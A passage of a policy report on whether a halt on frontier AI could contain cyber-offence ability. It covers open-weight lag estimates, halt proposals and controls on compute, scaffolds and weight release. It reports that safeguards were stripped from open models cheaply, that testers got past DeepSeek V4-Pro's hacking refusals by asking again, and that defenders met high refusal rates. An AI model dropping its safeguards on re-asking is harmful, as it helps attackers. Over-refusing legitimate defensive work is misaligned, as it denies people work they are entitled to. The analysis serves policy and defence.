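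Safeguards on open-weight models don't last either, as OpenAI's own test of gpt-oss showed. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed them from Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared within months of its release. When DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, the testers got past the refusal by asking again.

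A new test of an open-weight model can therefore lead only to a warning, which defenders can still use to decide what to fix first.

Theft turns a hosted model into something close to an open-weight one, though a stolen model would probably spread less widely, since a state that stole one would have good reason to keep it to itself. The developer can switch off its own service but not the thief's copy, and it may never learn that the copy exists, so the weights have to be protected before they are stolen. When OpenAI first suspected that Astra might be Critical, it announced stronger protection and encryption for the model's weights along with its other controls. During a halt, this protection would have to last for years and cover models just below the threshold, which a thief with a good scaffold might push past it.

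### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, based on tests of two leading Chinese models. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model had five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and was also tested on simulated networks.

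| Open-weight model | Short tasks | The Last Ones (corporate network) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | level with Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | as far as Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | level with Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The headline estimate of the lag fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new, so V4-Pro is more than seven months behind on long attacks. AISI has fewer cyber ranges than short tasks and treats the range results as weaker evidence. AISI had not tuned the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

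Haigh forecast in December 2026 that open models comparable to Astra would appear during 2027, assuming a lag of four to six months, Help Net Security reports. Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months to Astra's early September release gives January to April 2027, and the same calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra gives roughly March to June.

These dates depend on open-weight developers repeating the recent jumps as fast as they matched earlier progress, and AISI warned against inferring this from its July result. Since then, Kimi K3 has finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, a few months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. But The Decoder reports that in a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models at building exploits, though ahead of GLM-5.2. "During 2027" seems a reasonable forecast for long network attacks and a less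 certain one for exploit writing.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare by using the strongest closed models before anyone can run something similar without safeguards. If a halt left out open-weight developers, they would catch up within a year on past trends.

Even if a training halt covered every developer, they could still publish the weights of models they had already trained, unless the agreement also covered releases. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model before the date it had announced for publishing the weights. A halt on training alone that began between those dates would not have prevented publication.

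### What halt proposals cover after training

The best-known call for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI companies to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter did not restrict the use of existing models. It asked researchers to focus on making "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems" more accurate and safe, which would include much of what this report calls post-training enhancement. Fine-tuning GPT-4 would have breached the pause only if the result counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and the letter set no test for that.

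A shorter statement from October 2025 called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement doesn't specify which methods of development it would prohibit, so a fine-tune or a scaffold would fall under it only if it led to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. A fixed model could pass a cyber threshold long before that.

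MIRI's draft international agreement of November 2025 goes furthest. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. It would also prohibit "dangerous AI research" and have inspectors track AI chips and check what their owners do with them.

| Proposal | Fine-tuning | Inference computing | Scaffold research | Existing models |
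|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | only if the result is "more powerful than GPT-4" | not covered | not covered | stay in use, with more work on them |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | only if it leads to superintelligence | not covered | only if it leads to superintelligence | stay in use |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | banned above 10^23 operations | chips monitored, mainly to catch hidden training | banned if it counts as dangerous research | many stay in use |

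The 10^23 limit would cover only some of the fine-tuning described earlier. A rented H100 processor does at most roughly 10^15 operations a second, so at the price in the Princeton experiment a million dollars buys up to about 8 × 10^23 operations. The well-funded attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could therefore exceed the limit. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, the largest *Cyber-Zero* run took only about 10^20 operations, hundreds of times below the limit.

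Whether the research ban covers scaffolds would depend on how the parties interpret it. MIRI aims it at work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. A program that helps an agent keep track of a long intrusion might fall outside the ban, although the same program could help an agent do AI research. The draft also aims to preserve "many current, safe AI applications", and a model just below a cyber threshold would probably be among them when the agreement began.

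These proposals mostly aim to prevent something worse than Astra, so it would be unfair to fault them for leaving cyberattacks by existing models to other rules. But a government that adopted one to keep hacking ability below a certain level would also need rules about released models.

The "further development" that OpenAI promises to halt for a Critical model is similarly ambiguous, because it could include better scaffolds or only training.

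Toh and Jain's scheme would restrict access to AI systems but not their training. It would sort systems into three tiers and bar the public from downloading anything in the top one. Agents count as systems, and the tier depends partly on autonomy, so an agent that can run for long periods with authority to act could move up a tier even though its weights had not changed. A late crossing would then be a reason to tighten access. This would not work for a model whose weights are already public, which is why Toh and Jain want regulators or independent bodies to decide the tier before release.

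### Controls on computing, scaffolds and releases

A halt could go beyond the released models themselves and restrict what people use to improve them.

Capping inference compute would target the simplest source of gains, but it has the worst balance of benefit and harm. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 73.1 million tokens. Testers commonly allow up to 16 million tokens for one software repair, so a programmer whose agent fixes five bugs in a day could use as many, and a cap low enough to stop the Zero Energy intrusion would stop that work too.

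A developer could apply a lower token cap only to work that looks like hacking and could count the tokens each account used, though an attacker could spread a task over several accounts. If someone ran an open-weight model on a private machine, nobody else could count the tokens. The attack would not show up in spending either, because these models can cost so little to run. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token cyber range run costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6.

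Large data centres are easier for inspectors to find because they need a lot of power and chips. A cap on them would limit how many attacks a state could run at once. But at $168 a run, a million dollars buys about 6,000 intrusions like the one on Zero Energy, so the cap would have to be very tight to make much difference.

Limits on publishing scaffolds would be cheaper, and public breaches would be easy to see. The limits would slow the spread of good ideas, especially to attackers who can copy a scaffold but not write one. They would not stop people from developing scaffolds in private. Happe and Cito's Cochise has only 630 lines of code, so a competent team could write something like it in secret. The Astra models also built some of their own tools during AISI's test.

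A ban would also be hard to define. The scaffold that nearly doubled Claude Opus 5's score on command-line tasks was OpenHands, a general tool for software work. A rule that covered it would affect a large part of the software industry, and a rule limited to hacking scaffolds would miss it. A delay might work better than a ban. Researchers who find a large gain in hacking ability could tell the model's developer and the testers some weeks before publishing, much as security researchers warn software makers about flaws. For a hosted model, that would give the developer time to test it again and tighten access.

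Banning the release of weights for models near the threshold would achieve the most for the effort required. A regulator would have to make one decision per model, while the developer still controls it, and anyone could see if the weights were published. Private sharing between allies would be harder to detect.

A ban on releasing weights would hurt people who depend on open models. AISI points out that organisations can run these models on their own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them not to change. Researchers who study how models work also often need the weights. A ban limited to models near the cyber threshold would leave weaker models available, but these would fall further behind the best closed models over time.

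Such a bar also depends on nearly every capable developer accepting it, since a single developer outside the agreement could defeat it. Özcan and colleagues report that after OpenAI published gpt-oss with its worst-case tests, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without comparable tests. They therefore want shared standards for open releases.

| Control | Main cost | Could others detect a breach? |
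|---|---|---|
| Cap on inference computing | ordinary users of long-running agents | on hosted models and in large data centres, but not on private machines |
| Limit on publishing scaffolds | research and software work | yes if someone publishes, no if they keep it private |
| Bar on releasing weights near the threshold | people who need to run or study models themselves | yes for a public release, rarely for private sharing |

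### Defenders need the same tools

A well-supported objection to a halt is that anything that keeps a capable model or scaffold from attackers can also keep it from the people who fix software. In the UK, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly sessions in which teams used advanced models to search government code for flaws. The organisers gave the teams model access and "let them build their own tooling", then kept whatever worked best, according to the UK Government. A strict halt might prohibit this kind of scaffold research.

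Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said that government teams were finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find (Expert Insights, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). The maintainers of the Linux kernel patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month that autumn, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). So far, defenders seem to have used AI tools on a larger scale than attackers have, though attacks may take longer to come to light.

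Safeguards already get in defenders' way. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them had been running into high refusal rates on the leading models, and OpenAI offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders partly in response. Vetting users is better than a general ban because defenders' and attackers' techniques overlap too much to allow some and ban others. For example, defenders often have to write an exploit for a flaw to find out whether it is serious.

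But vetting favours organisations that can prove who they are and afford the service. OpenAI treats sales to defenders as an important source of revenue, according to Fortune, so large customers will probably come first. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them. An open-weight model is the easiest tool for such people to get, and a ban on releasing weights would leave them without such a tool unless governments or developers gave them hosted access.

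A bar on open release would give vetted defenders more time with models that attackers can't run privately, which a halt alone would not do. How much time depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If defenders could use a Critical model for two years before anyone released the weights of a similar one, they could work through a great deal of old code. If they had only the four to seven months that AISI measured, many organisations would still be deciding who should lead that work when the time ran out.
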